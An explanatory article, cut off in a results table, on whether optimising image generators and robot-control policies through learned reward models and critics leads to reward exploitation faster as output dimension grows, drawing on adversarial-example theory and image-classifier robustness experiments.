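# Output dimension and the exploitation of learned evaluators

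## Learned evaluators and training through their gradients

A learned evaluator is a neural network that scores the output of another system. The output can be a picture, a robot's movement or anything else that can be represented as a list of numbers, and the score is a single number. Engineers use evaluators when nobody can write a formula for quality, or when the real consequences of an output appear only much later. A second network produces the outputs, and a training algorithm adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the scores.

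Because a neural network is differentiable, the training algorithm can compute how the evaluator's score would respond to a slight change in each number of the output, and can push outputs towards higher scores. This is an efficient way to train, but it reinforces whatever raises the score, including changes that don't improve quality. An argument from research on image classifiers suggests that training should go wrong faster when the output consists of many numbers. Image generation and robot control both use this kind of training, and their outputs differ greatly in size.

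### Reward models and critics

For images, the evaluator is usually a reward model. Engineers train it on human ratings or preferences to predict how people would judge an image that nobody has rated, and they usually keep it fixed while they train an image generator against it. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) uses several reward models. The LAION aesthetic predictor rates an image from 1 to 10 with a feedforward network on top of CLIP, an encoder that turns a picture into a list of features. It scores the image alone. Human Preference Score v2 and PickScore also take into account the prompt, which is the text that describes the wanted picture. Their developers showed people two generated images for the same prompt, asked them to choose the better one, and fine-tuned a CLIP-type encoder on those choices.

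In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the evaluator is called a critic. One example task is the "cheetah", a two-legged simulated runner from *dm_control* (2020), a common suite of control tasks. At each time step, a network called the policy, or actor, takes the state of the body as input and outputs an action, which is six numbers between −1 and 1. The simulator then gives a reward proportional to forward speed, up to a maximum of 1 at ten metres per second. The reward for a single step is a poor measure of the action, since a lurch that gains speed now may end in a fall. Actions are therefore judged by the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) uses a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a runner that earned the full reward forever would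 have a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The critic, written Q(s, a), estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

The critic has no correct scores to learn from, so the algorithm of Lillicrap and colleagues, DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), stores the robot's experience and trains the critic towards the reward the simulator gave plus 0.99 times the score that a slowly changing copy of the critic gives to the policy's next action. The critic therefore keeps changing as the policy changes. If the policy moves to an action that the critic scores too highly, the robot performs it, the disappointing reward is stored, and the critic's estimate can come down. A frozen reward model can't be corrected in this way. But because the critic learns partly from its own estimates, an error in one state can spread to the targets for others.

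### How the score reaches the parameters

Write the output as x = (x₁, …, x_d), the evaluator's score as r(x), and the parameters of the network that produced x as θ. The reward gradient is the list of derivatives ∂r/∂x₁, …, ∂r/∂x_d, with one entry for each number in the output. It gives the rate at which the score would change if that number alone moved slightly. The chain rule of calculus turns this into an instruction for a parameter:

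∂r/∂θ = (∂r/∂x₁)(∂x₁/∂θ) + … + (∂r/∂x_d)(∂x_d/∂θ)

The first factor in each term comes from the evaluator and the second from the generator or policy. The algorithm then moves θ a little in the direction that raises r, which is called "training through the evaluator".

Suppose a policy has a single parameter θ and outputs two joint torques, θ and 2θ, and the critic's derivatives at the current action are 0.5 for the first torque and −0.1 for the second. The derivative for the parameter is 0.5 × 1 + (−0.1) × 2 = 0.3. With a step size of 0.1, θ rises by 0.03, the first torque by 0.03 and the second by 0.06, and the critic's score should rise by about 0.009. The second torque rises even though its derivative is negative, because both torques depend on the same parameter. The critic's gradient gives a direction for every output coordinate, but the output can change only in ways the parameters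 allow.

For control, Lillicrap and colleagues average this product over states drawn from stored experience. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes the same calculation as backpropagation, the standard algorithm for applying the chain rule layer by layer, through the combined critic and actor networks. The approach remains in use, and *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) describes the same gradient ascent on the critic's output.

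Silver and colleagues proved in 2014 that the product of the two factors gives the gradient of the policy's true performance. Their theorem applies to the true action-value function, but in practice the algorithm uses a learned approximation. *How to Learn a Useful Critic?* (2020) explains that designers typically look for a critic with a small error in its predicted values. But the actor's update uses only the critic's slope with respect to the action. A critic can predict returns accurately for the actions in its training data and still slope the wrong way between them.

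The gradient's path is longer for images. Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in stages. It works on a latent, a compressed version of the image, and a separate decoder network turns the finished latent into pixels. The reward gradient passes from the pixels back through the decoder and then through the 50 denoising steps used in these experiments. Training updated a small set of weights added to the denoising network and left the decoder unchanged. Clark and colleagues also tried limiting the backward pass to the last few denoising steps or only the final one.

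Other methods use the evaluator's scores without its derivatives. The simplest is re-ranking, for example generating 16 images and keeping the one that scores highest. Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization (DDPO), a reinforcement-learning method that Clark and colleagues used for comparison, generates images, scores them and raises the probability of the denoising steps that led to high scores. Such methods also work with evaluators that have no usable derivative, but they get only one number per image, whereas the reward gradient provides one for every pixel value. They can also exploit flaws in the evaluator, since they too select for high scores, but they have to generate an image that benefits from a flaw before they can favour it. The gradient leads towards any nearby flaw that raises the score.

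### Exploitation and adversarial examples

Exploitation occurs when the evaluator's score rises while the quality it is meant to measure stays flat or falls. Suppose the raters of the training images tended to like strong colours. A reward model trained on their ratings may give extra points for saturation, and a generator trained through it will increase saturation well beyond what any rater would enjoy. Clark and colleagues use the common name "reward hacking" for such failures.

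A critic predicts the return a policy will get, so researchers can measure its overestimation by running the policy and checking how far the prediction exceeds the actual return. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average return over 1,000 episodes. There is no equivalent measurement for images, so researchers have to ask people or use a second evaluator. Clark and colleagues trained on Human Preference Score v2 and tested with PickScore, which they call an approximate measure. Two reward models built from similar encoders may share some errors, so this kind of test can miss exploitation that a person would notice.

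Fujimoto and colleagues also give a short argument for why following a learned critic tends to produce overestimation. It compares two equal-sized updates of the same policy, one following the learned critic's gradient and the other following the gradient of the true value. If the steps are small enough, the first update gives the policy with the higher learned score, and the second gives the policy with the higher true value. The argument also assumes that the critic does not, on average, undervalue the second policy. Then the first policy's learned score is at least as high as the second's learned score, which is at least as high as the second's true value, which is at least as high as the first's true value. So the critic either overestimates the policy it helped to train or scores it exactly right. Without the assumption, this conclusion could fail, since the critic might score everything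 too low. Fujimoto and colleagues accept that the error from one update may be tiny, but they worry that it builds up over many. The argument establishes the direction of the error but not its size, and it does not involve the output dimension.

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that greatly alters a network's output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with two pictures of a panda that look the same to the human eye. A classifier labels the original correctly and the altered one incorrectly. Szegedy and colleagues first observed the effect in 2013. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the linear explanation, which attributes the effect to many tiny changes that add up across the coordinates of a high-dimensional input.

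Because a generator's output is the evaluator's input, training through a reward model uses the same derivative with respect to the pixels that an attacker would compute to fool it. If the score jumps while the picture looks the same, the quality has not changed and the result counts as exploitation. But an attacker edits one input and keeps the change within a set limit, while training adjusts parameters, which shifts the outputs for many prompts or states together. Training also has no limit on the change unless an engineer adds one. Exploitation is a broader term than adversarial attack because it includes changes anyone can see, such as a generator drifting into a garish style.

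### How many numbers an output contains

The output dimension, d, is how many numbers make up one output. The evaluator's other inputs do not count towards it. In the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, a standard simulated robot task, the critic takes in 348 numbers for the state of the robot's body and 17 for the action. The policy update holds the state fixed and adjusts only the action, so d is 17. The prompt that accompanies an image also stays fixed, so it does not count. Episode length does not affect d either. The cheetah's policy outputs 6,000 numbers over 1,000 steps, but the critic scores six at a time.

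Most simulated robots have actions made up of 3 to 40 numbers. EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)*, a reference page for widely used tasks, lists 3 for a one-legged hopper and 6 for its cheetah. The Farama Foundation's *Ant* has 8, one torque for each hinge of its four-legged body. More recent benchmarks are similar. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) covers 103 tasks whose actions have 1 to 39 numbers, and *Generative Actor-Critic with Soft Bridge Policies* (2026) uses humanoids with 19 and 21 and a dog with 38. A few simulated bodies are larger, including a humanoid with 56 joints in *dm_control* and one with 69 action numbers in *RLZero* (2024).

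For images, the number of output dimensions depends on whether one counts them in the latent or in the finished image. *Diffusion Models* (2025) flattens the latent into a list whose length is height times width times the number of channels. *Exploring the Representation Manifolds of Stable Diffusion* (2023) and *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* (2024) both give the latent as 4 × 64 × 64 and the finished image as 3 × 512 × 512.

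| Output | Output dimension (d) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one action | 3 | EnvPool |
| Cheetah, one action | 6 | *dm_control* |
| Ant, one action | 8 | Farama Foundation |
| Humanoid, one action | 17 or 21, depending on the suite | Farama Foundation; *dm_control* |
| Dog, one action | 38 | *dm_control* |
| Stable Diffusion latent (4 × 64 × 64) | 16,384 | *Exploring the Representation Manifolds of Stable Diffusion* |
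| Colour image (3 × 512 × 512) | 786,432 | *Exploring the Representation Manifolds of Stable Diffusion* |

The latent in Stable Diffusion has about 430 times as many numbers as the dog's action, and the image has 48 times as many as the latent. Either size could arguably be called the output dimension, since the denoising network produces the latent and the reward model scores the image.

### Three meanings of "fast"

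The claim that exploitation happens faster in high dimensions is ambiguous. "Faster" could mean fewer training steps (updates to the generator's or policy's parameters), fewer evaluator queries (requests for a score or a gradient), or less movement of the output from its starting point.

The number of training steps does not determine the number of reward queries. In their smaller experiments, Clark and colleagues ran 2,000 training steps with four images in each, or 8,000 images. The plain form of their method needs one reward gradient per image. A refined form also takes gradients for two slightly altered copies of each image, which makes 24,000 gradients in the same number of steps. The version of DDPO in their comparison instead makes several updates from one query.

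Control papers usually count time steps in the simulator, which is yet another quantity. In DDPG, each time step brings one policy update, computed on 64 stored states for the tasks without camera input. A run of 2.5 million time steps, the most that Lillicrap and colleagues allowed, takes up to 160 million gradients from the critic for the policy updates alone. A policy that began to exploit its critic halfway through such a run would look very slow beside an image generator that did so after 1,000 steps, but the difference would be weak evidence about the effect of output dimension. The critic would also have changed with every step.

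Distance is the measure closest to the adversarial argument, which concerns how much the score can change when the input moves a little. A training step doesn't move the output a fixed distance, since the distance depends on the step size and on how strongly the output responds to the parameters. The maximum possible distance also differs between outputs. Each number in the cheetah's action lies between −1 and 1, so it can change by at most 2. In one experiment with images, Clark and colleagues use something close to a limit on distance, a penalty on the squared difference between the noise predictions of the trained model and those of the original.

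Suppose one network learns by following the gradient of another network's score. Does the score stop reflecting real quality sooner when the output is a picture made of hundreds of thousands of numbers than when it is a robot's action made of six? If so, is the difference in output dimension the reason?

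## The linear argument and how it scales with dimension

The linear explanation of adversarial examples is the main reason to expect output dimension to matter. It begins with the simplest possible evaluator, which multiplies each number in the output by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

r(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

This evaluator's reward gradient is the list of weights, w, at every output. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy worked out how far small changes to x can move such a weighted sum. They studied image classifiers, which compute a score for each possible label, but the same arithmetic applies to a network that computes one score for quality.

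### Many small changes to a weighted sum

Goodfellow and colleagues started from the limited precision of the input. Digital images often store each pixel value in 8 bits, so they discard any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range from darkest to brightest. A sensible classifier should not respond to changes below that size. They therefore let each coordinate change by at most a small amount ε and looked for the largest effect within that limit.

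Write the change as δ = (δ₁, …, δ_d). The new score is the old score plus a second sum:

r(x + δ) = r(x) + w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_d δ_d

Each term in the second sum involves only one coordinate, so the terms can be maximised one at a time. If w₁ is positive, the best choice for δ₁ is +ε. If w₁ is negative, the best choice is −ε, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. In both cases the term equals ε|w₁|. The best change is therefore δ = ε sign(w), where sign(w) replaces each weight by +1 or −1, and the score rises by

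ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

Here ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of w, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) derives the same limit from Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on such sums, and notes that this change reaches it exactly, so no other change within the budget does better.

If m is the average absolute value of the weights, the absolute values sum to m × d, and the gain is ε × m × d. (Goodfellow and colleagues write n for the dimension, so their formula is εmn.) Suppose the five weights are 0.3, −0.2, 0.1, −0.4 and 0.5, and ε is 0.01. The best change is +0.01, −0.01, +0.01, −0.01 and +0.01, and the gain is 0.01 × 1.5 = 0.015. With 5,000 weights of the same average size, the gain would be 15, although no coordinate would move by more than 0.01.

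Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to "accidental steganography", steganography being the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary picture. A weighted sum picks up whatever lines up with its weights, even when the picture contains much stronger signals.

### The fast gradient sign method

Close to any particular output x, a neural network behaves roughly like a weighted sum, with its derivatives as the weights. If g is the reward gradient at x, then r(x + δ) is approximately r(x) + g₁δ₁ + … + g_d δ_d. The best change within the budget is then approximately ε sign(g), and the gain is approximately ε‖g‖₁.

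Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into an attack, which they named the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient with one backward pass through the network, then moves every pixel value up or down by ε according to the sign of its derivative. They used the gradient of the classifier's training cost because their attacker wants to cause errors. An attack on an evaluator uses the gradient of the score instead.

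Goodfellow and colleagues expected the linear approximation to be good because designers build networks from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. When the researchers moved a handwritten digit along the attack direction and recorded a trained network's scores, the score curves were visibly made of straight segments.

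When the attack could move each pixel by a quarter of its range, the error rate of a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of digits changed by the same amount. People can still read these digits, though the changes are easy to see. For GoogLeNet, a much larger classifier for photographs, moving each pixel by about the smallest step in an 8-bit image changed the label of the example picture.

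### Weights shrink as the number of inputs grows

The gain, ε × m × d, is proportional to d only if the average weight stays the same size as d increases. Whether the gain is large also depends on how much scores usually vary, since a rise of 15 is small if ordinary scores differ by thousands.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected on the second ground. The original score w·x is also a sum of d terms, so it grows along with the gain and their ratio stays constant. As an illustration, they enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation, added some noise, and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To make the classifiers misclassify 99% of the test digits, they needed changes with an L2 norm (the root of the summed squares) of 4.6 for the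 small images and 31 for the large ones. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, although the dimension had risen from 784 to 40,000.

Whether the ratio is constant depends on how the terms of w·x combine. In an image enlarged by interpolation, neighbouring pixels have nearly the same value. Tanay and Griffin's classifier also gave them nearly the same weight, because its weights looked like the average 3 minus the average 7. The terms therefore reinforce one another, and the ordinary score grows as fast as the attack's gain. But if the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image, most of the terms cancel, and a sum of d independent terms with an average of zero typically grows only as √d. The terms of the attack's gain do not cancel, so the ratio of that gain to the ordinary score grows as √d.

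A network with random weights is of this second kind, and every network starts out that way. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2019), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues used this to correct the original formula. Engineers normally draw the starting weights with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs per neuron, so that signals neither grow nor shrink too much from one layer to the next. If a neuron has d inputs of variance 1 and weights of variance 1/d, each term wᵢxᵢ has variance 1/d, and the sum of the d terms has variance 1 for any d. The typical weight has size 1/√d, and putting m ∝ 1/√d into ε × m × d gives a gain proportional to ε√d. Doubling the width and height of an image quadruples d but only doubles the gain.

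Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that this also holds for deep networks at the start of training. They make these assumptions:

- Each neuron after the input passes through a ReLU, which switches off half of the signals independently of the weights.
- The neurons form layers, and no path through the network visits a layer twice.
- Every weight has mean zero and variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron.
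- Weights in different layers are independent, and weights into the same neuron are uncorrelated.

Their Theorem 4 applies to fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. In these networks, the derivative of each output with respect to each input number has a typical size of 1/√d, so the increase in the classifier's loss under a per-coordinate budget is proportional to √d. Theorem 5 extends the analysis to any feedforward network with linear connections and ReLUs, including convolutional networks, the standard design for images. The L2 norm of each output's gradient does not depend on d. The individual derivatives also shrink as 1/√d under the extra condition that all inputs connect to the output in statistically the same way, which convolutional networks meet except near the edges of the image.

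In the proof, the derivative of the output with respect to one input number is a sum over all paths from that input to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if a ReLU along the way is off. The products for different paths are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add. For example, a network with d inputs, hidden layers of 100 and 50 neurons, and one output has 100 × 50 = 5,000 paths from each input. The factor of 2 in the variance of the weights makes up for the half that the ReLUs switch off, so the mean square of each path is 1/d × 1/100 × 1/50. Adding up the 5,000 paths gives 1/d, which doesn't depend on the widths of the hidden layers. Summing over all d inputs gives the gradient a mean squared L2 norm of 1, whatever the input size.

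An evaluator's score corresponds to one output of such a network, so the result applies directly. But training changes the weights and breaks the assumptions. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues treat the theorems as order-of-magnitude estimates for trained networks and support them with experiments. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) also reports that attacks on trained classifiers become easier as resolution rises.

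The gain also depends on the network's architecture. The theorems do not cover residual connections, which let a signal skip layers and appear in the CLIP encoders behind many reward models. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also show that average pooling, where a layer replaces each block of values with its mean, shrinks the gradient. Two rounds of pooling over 2 × 2 blocks cut its L2 norm to a quarter. In theory, a network that reduced the whole image to one value per channel by average pooling alone would have a gain that didn't grow with d, but the pooled networks they trained were less robust than this predicts.

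### Six torques and 786,432 pixel values

Suppose a linear evaluator's gradient has an L2 norm of 1, and the numbers in the output vary independently, each with variance 1. The scores of ordinary outputs then have a standard deviation of 1, so a gain of 1 raises an average output's score above those of about five in six ordinary outputs. Let ε be 0.01, so that each number can move by up to 1% of its standard deviation.

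The gain is ε times the L1 norm, so the L1 norm has to come from the L2 norm. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, show that the gradient of a random two-layer network looks approximately like a list of independent draws from a bell curve, each of typical size 1/√d. The average absolute value of such a draw is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. Adding up d of them gives an L1 norm of about 0.8√d, and the gain is

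0.8 × ε × √d

The Stable Diffusion latent has 16,384 numbers, so the gain is 0.8 × 0.01 × √16,384 = 0.8 × 0.01 × 128 ≈ 1.0. The table gives the same calculation for four outputs, along with the effect of moving each number by 0.01 in a random direction and the change per number that would produce a gain of 1.

| Output | d | Gain from the best change of 0.01 | Typical effect of a random change of 0.01 | Change per number for a gain of 1 |
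|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah action | 6 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| Humanoid action | 17 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Stable Diffusion latent | 16,384 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.0098 |
| Colour image | 786,432 | 7.1 | 0.01 | 0.0014 |

The 7.1 for the image assumes that the evaluator stays linear far beyond the scores it normally gives, so the last column is more informative. If the cheetah's torques are spread evenly over their range from −1 to 1, their standard deviation is about 0.58, and a gain of 1 requires a shift of about 0.3 in every torque. That is 15% of the full range, enough to change how the robot runs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' images had a standard deviation of about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a gain of 1 requires a shift of only about 0.0003 per pixel value, one fourteenth of the step between neighbouring levels in an 8-bit image. Saving the image in that format would erase most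 of the change, but a reward model that receives the unrounded values during training would still respond to it.

### Aligned and random changes

The random column is the same in every row because of cancellation. If a coin flip decides whether each number goes up or down by ε, the positive and negative contributions to the score tend to offset each other. The total change averages zero, and its typical size is ε times the L2 norm of the gradient, which is 0.01 here for any d. The best change is therefore about 0.8√d times as effective as a random one of the same size, a factor of 2 for the cheetah and about 700 for the image.

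*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that, for linear classifiers, random noise has to be longer than the worst-case change by a factor proportional to √d before it flips the label. In an example with 2,500 dimensions, the classifier withstood random noise at least 15 times as large as the smallest harmful change. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends the result to nonlinear classifiers, as long as the boundary between the classes doesn't curve too much. It also shows that an attacker restricted to a random subspace of m dimensions needs a change about √(d/m) times as long as an unrestricted attacker does. With 1% of the dimensions, the change has to be 10 times as long, which may still be too small to notice. The subspace corresponds loosely to the directions in which a generator's parameters can move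 its output, except that those directions aren't random.

Training on random noise offers little protection for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network trained on digits with random noise misclassified 86.2% of digits attacked with the fast gradient sign method, compared with 89.4% for a network trained normally. Training on attacked digits reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

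This comparison matters when choosing between following the reward gradient and selecting outputs with high scores. Suppose a program tries 16 random changes of size 0.01 and keeps the one with the highest score. The best of 16 draws from a bell curve averages about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the gain is a little under 0.02 at any dimension. For the cheetah, this is about as good as following the gradient. For the image, the gradient gains roughly 400 times as much.

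### The budget decides the result

All of these figures assume a per-coordinate budget. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues state the general rule that the best gain is approximately the budget times a norm of the gradient, where the norm depends on how the size of the change is measured. A limit on each coordinate gives the L1 norm, and a limit on the L2 length of the whole change gives the L2 norm. In the L2 case, the best change points along the gradient, and if the gradient norm is 1, the gain equals the permitted length and does not grow with d.

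Under a limit per coordinate, the gain grows with dimension because larger outputs can move further in total. Moving each number by 0.01 gives a total L2 length of 0.01√d, which is 0.024 for the cheetah and 8.9 for the image. The image gains about 360 times as much as the cheetah because it moves about 360 times as far, so the trend disappears if the total L2 length is limited instead. A limit on the sum of the absolute changes would reverse the trend, because the best strategy would be to put the entire change into the coordinate with the largest derivative, and in these networks the largest derivative shrinks as d increases.

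Simon-Gabriel and colleagues defend the per-coordinate limit for images. Natural images have similar statistics at different resolutions, so an image's L2 length grows as √d. A fixed change per pixel therefore keeps the ratio of the image's length to the change's length constant, and they think the human eye is sensitive to this ratio. In every row of the worked example, the change is 1% of the output's length. Tanay and Griffin call the limit reasonable but arbitrary, because visibility also depends on how many pixels change. Under this limit, a change of ε in one corner pixel is as large as a change of ε in every pixel.

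Neither limit describes training very well. Suppose an algorithm could adjust the output directly by adding α times the reward gradient. If the gradient had a norm of 1, each step would have an L2 length of α and raise the score by about α, whether the output was six torques or 786,432 pixel values. The number of steps needed for a given gain would therefore not depend on d. The change per number would still shrink as 1/√d, so for a gain of 1 each torque would move by about 0.41 and each pixel value by about 0.0011. On this account, a high dimension lets the score rise with less change to each number, so the rise is less likely to come with a real change in the picture. An algorithm that moved every number by the same amount, as the fast gradient sign method does, would also need fewer steps as d grew.

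### How far the linear approximation reaches

The arithmetic also depends on the evaluator staying nearly linear over the whole change. Montanari and Wu prove that random networks are nearly linear along the gradient, though they don't prove this for every direction around the input. In their setting, the input has an L2 length of √d and the output is of order 1. A step along the gradient whose length is small compared with √d flips the sign of the output with a probability that approaches 1 as d grows. The result holds for wide networks with no upper limit on width and for many activation functions, including some that are not smooth.

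Earlier proofs cover narrower cases. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) shows that one step of length about 1 is enough to find an adversarial example. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows that a similar distance is enough for deeper networks whose layers shrink from input to output, if the attacker follows the gradient continuously. Both results describe what happens as d becomes very large, so they are informative about images but guarantee nothing for an action with six numbers.

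Trained networks are harder to analyse, but a ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) proves that the linear argument carries over to such a network if the input lies far enough from the edge of its region. The required distance is roughly the size of the output divided by the L2 norm of the gradient, so it is shorter when the gradient is larger.

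Some training methods destroy the linearity. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* describes defences that make the gradient small at the training images but leave the network sharply curved nearby, so the linear approximation becomes useless. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports a sudden loss of linearity during training on single-step attacks, measured by how closely gradients at neighbouring points agree. In one network this agreement had fallen to 0.08, and setting one group of weights to zero restored it to 0.71. Both cases involve networks trained to resist attacks, and reward models and critics usually aren't trained that way.

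Curvature is a weaker obstacle to training than to a one-step attack. A generator or policy moves in many small steps, and the algorithm computes a new gradient after each one, so the evaluator only has to be nearly linear within each step. Curvature does make the predicted total gain less reliable, because the direction that raises the score may turn during training, and changes from different steps may partly cancel.

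### When a small change is a real change

Tanay and Griffin constructed a case where following a linear classifier's gradient really changes an image's class. They made two classes of 100 × 100 pixel images. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half and gave nearly equal weight to every pixel on the right. Following its gradient from an image in the black class turned the right half grey and then white, which made the image a genuine member of the other class. The classifier had thousands of relevant dimensions but no adversarial examples, because its weights matched the real difference between the classes.

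Petersen and Zech give a more general version in which the true answer also comes from a weighted sum, with its own weights. A small change can fool the classifier whenever the input lies closer to the classifier's boundary than to the true one, and the danger grows with the angle between the two lists of weights. The same reasoning applies to an evaluator. Suppose the evaluator's gradient and the gradient of true quality both have an L2 norm of 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. A step of length 1 along the evaluator's gradient then raises the score by 1 and true quality by 0.6. At a cosine of 0, quality doesn't change. Random networks are close to this extreme because their weights contain no information about quality, whereas a trained reward model should share part of its gradient with human judgement. If the rest of its gradient consists of many small errors spread over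 all the pixels, their effects add up as in the linear argument.

### The argument as five premises

For a generator or policy trained through an evaluator, the argument concludes that the score can rise by about 0.8ε√d while quality stays the same, so larger outputs leave more room for exploitation. It depends on five premises:

1. The evaluator is nearly linear over the step. If it curves, the gain may be smaller or larger than the gradient predicts.
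2. The evaluator's gradient is spread over many coordinates, and its L2 norm does not shrink as d grows. If only 100 of an image's pixel values affected the score, the gain in the worked example would be 0.08 and not 7.1.
3. Training can move all the coordinates, each in the direction that its own derivative favours. A generator whose parameters move thousands of pixels together may not be able to do this.
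4. The limit on the step applies to each coordinate. Under a limit on the total L2 distance, the gain is the same at every dimension.
5. Changes of this size leave true quality unchanged. This is plausible for a shift of a fraction of a brightness level in each pixel, but much less so for a shift of 0.3 in each of the cheetah's torques, which the simulator would turn into a different movement.

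## Does vulnerability grow with dimension in trained networks?

The √d rule describes networks with random weights. Training could break either of the first two premises by making the evaluator strongly curved or by making its gradient shrink as the output gets larger. Image classifiers are the most direct check because researchers can show a network the same pictures at several sizes while keeping the task the same. They either enlarge small pictures, which adds pixels but no information, or shrink large ones, which removes fine detail along with the pixels.

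### Enlarging small images

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the 32 × 32 pixel colour photographs of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes, to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying each pixel into a block. The largest version has 196,608 numbers per image, 64 times the original 3,072, so √d is 8 times as large. They trained separate convolutional networks for each size, all with the same number of parameters, and spread out the filters of the larger ones so that each filter covered a similar part of the picture.

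A network could in principle ignore the extra pixels. Suppose it averages each 8 × 8 block and then applies a classifier for small images. Each of the 64 copies of a pixel then has 1/64 of the original pixel's derivative, so the L1 norm of the gradient stays the same. An attacker with a per-coordinate budget therefore gains nothing from the larger size.

Ordinary training did not find this solution. On test images, the average L1 norm of the gradient grew in proportion to √d, as the theorems predict for random weights. As d grew, an attacker could change the networks' labels for more images, even though accuracy on unaltered images was the same at all four sizes. The attacker could move each pixel value by only 0.08% of its range, about a fifth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

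Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also trained networks on attacked images. Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes several small gradient steps and pulls the image back whenever the total change exceeds a set budget. As they raised the training budget, the gradient norm grew more slowly with √d and eventually stopped growing. By then, accuracy on ordinary images had begun to fall, but networks with the same accuracy were about equally vulnerable at every image size, as if PGD training had shrunk the pictures back to 32 pixels before classifying them. The extra vulnerability therefore came from how ordinary training used the extra inputs.

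During training, the gradient norm fell on the training images and rose on the test images, and the gap between the two grew as √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks may return to something like their initial gradients away from the training points. This would matter for a reward model, because a generator trained against it can produce images unlike any that people rated. Stopping training early reduced vulnerability. On the largest images, the classification loss on test images began to rise after about 40 passes through the data, and vulnerability rose with it, although the error rate kept falling.

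Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the linearity premise on another set of CIFAR-10 networks, trained with several defences, including direct penalties on the gradient, training on single-step attacks and training on PGD attacks. When they plotted vulnerability against the average gradient norm, the networks fell almost on a single curve, whatever the defence. If curvature had played a large part, networks with equal gradient norms should have differed in vulnerability. Other attack methods shifted the curve up or down but left its shape nearly unchanged. The L1 and L2 norms of the gradients were also proportional to each other across these networks, as expected if the gradient is spread over many coordinates of similar size. These checks support both premises for changes of up to 0.5% of the pixel range, a little more than one 8-bit step.

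### Shrinking large images

Real high-resolution photographs contain detail that images enlarged by copying pixels do not. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with about 80,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large photo collection, sorted into 12 classes and shrunk from 256 pixels a side. Vulnerability depended on dimension in essentially the same way. But PGD training now gave a better compromise between accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones, so the networks were using the extra detail.

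Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues carried out a much larger test of this kind in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank three sets of images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 pictures made by 10 image generators, and the classifier has to name the generator.

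The researchers used four network designs: MobileNet, ResNet-50, EfficientNet and a small classifier on top of a frozen CLIP encoder. They tested each design undefended and with three separate defences: adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input and a denoising step. With three datasets and four sizes, this made 192 networks. For each network, they used PGD to search for the smallest change that would alter the label of each correctly classified image. They recorded the mean squared change per input value that was enough to alter the label for 90% of these images.

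The mean squared change is the squared L2 length of the change divided by d. An image 400 pixels a side has d = 480,000, 39 times the 12,288 of a 64-pixel image. If the same L2 length fools the network at both sizes, the mean squared change must fall 39-fold. The √d rule predicts this fall, since fooling networks with the same gradient norm and the same gap between scores takes a change of the same L2 length. If every pixel value had to move as far at 400 pixels as at 64, the mean squared change would stay the same. The table shows the results for the most robust network at each size.

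| Images | Mean squared change at 64 pixels | At 400 pixels | Fall | Growth in total L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 15-fold | 1.6-fold |
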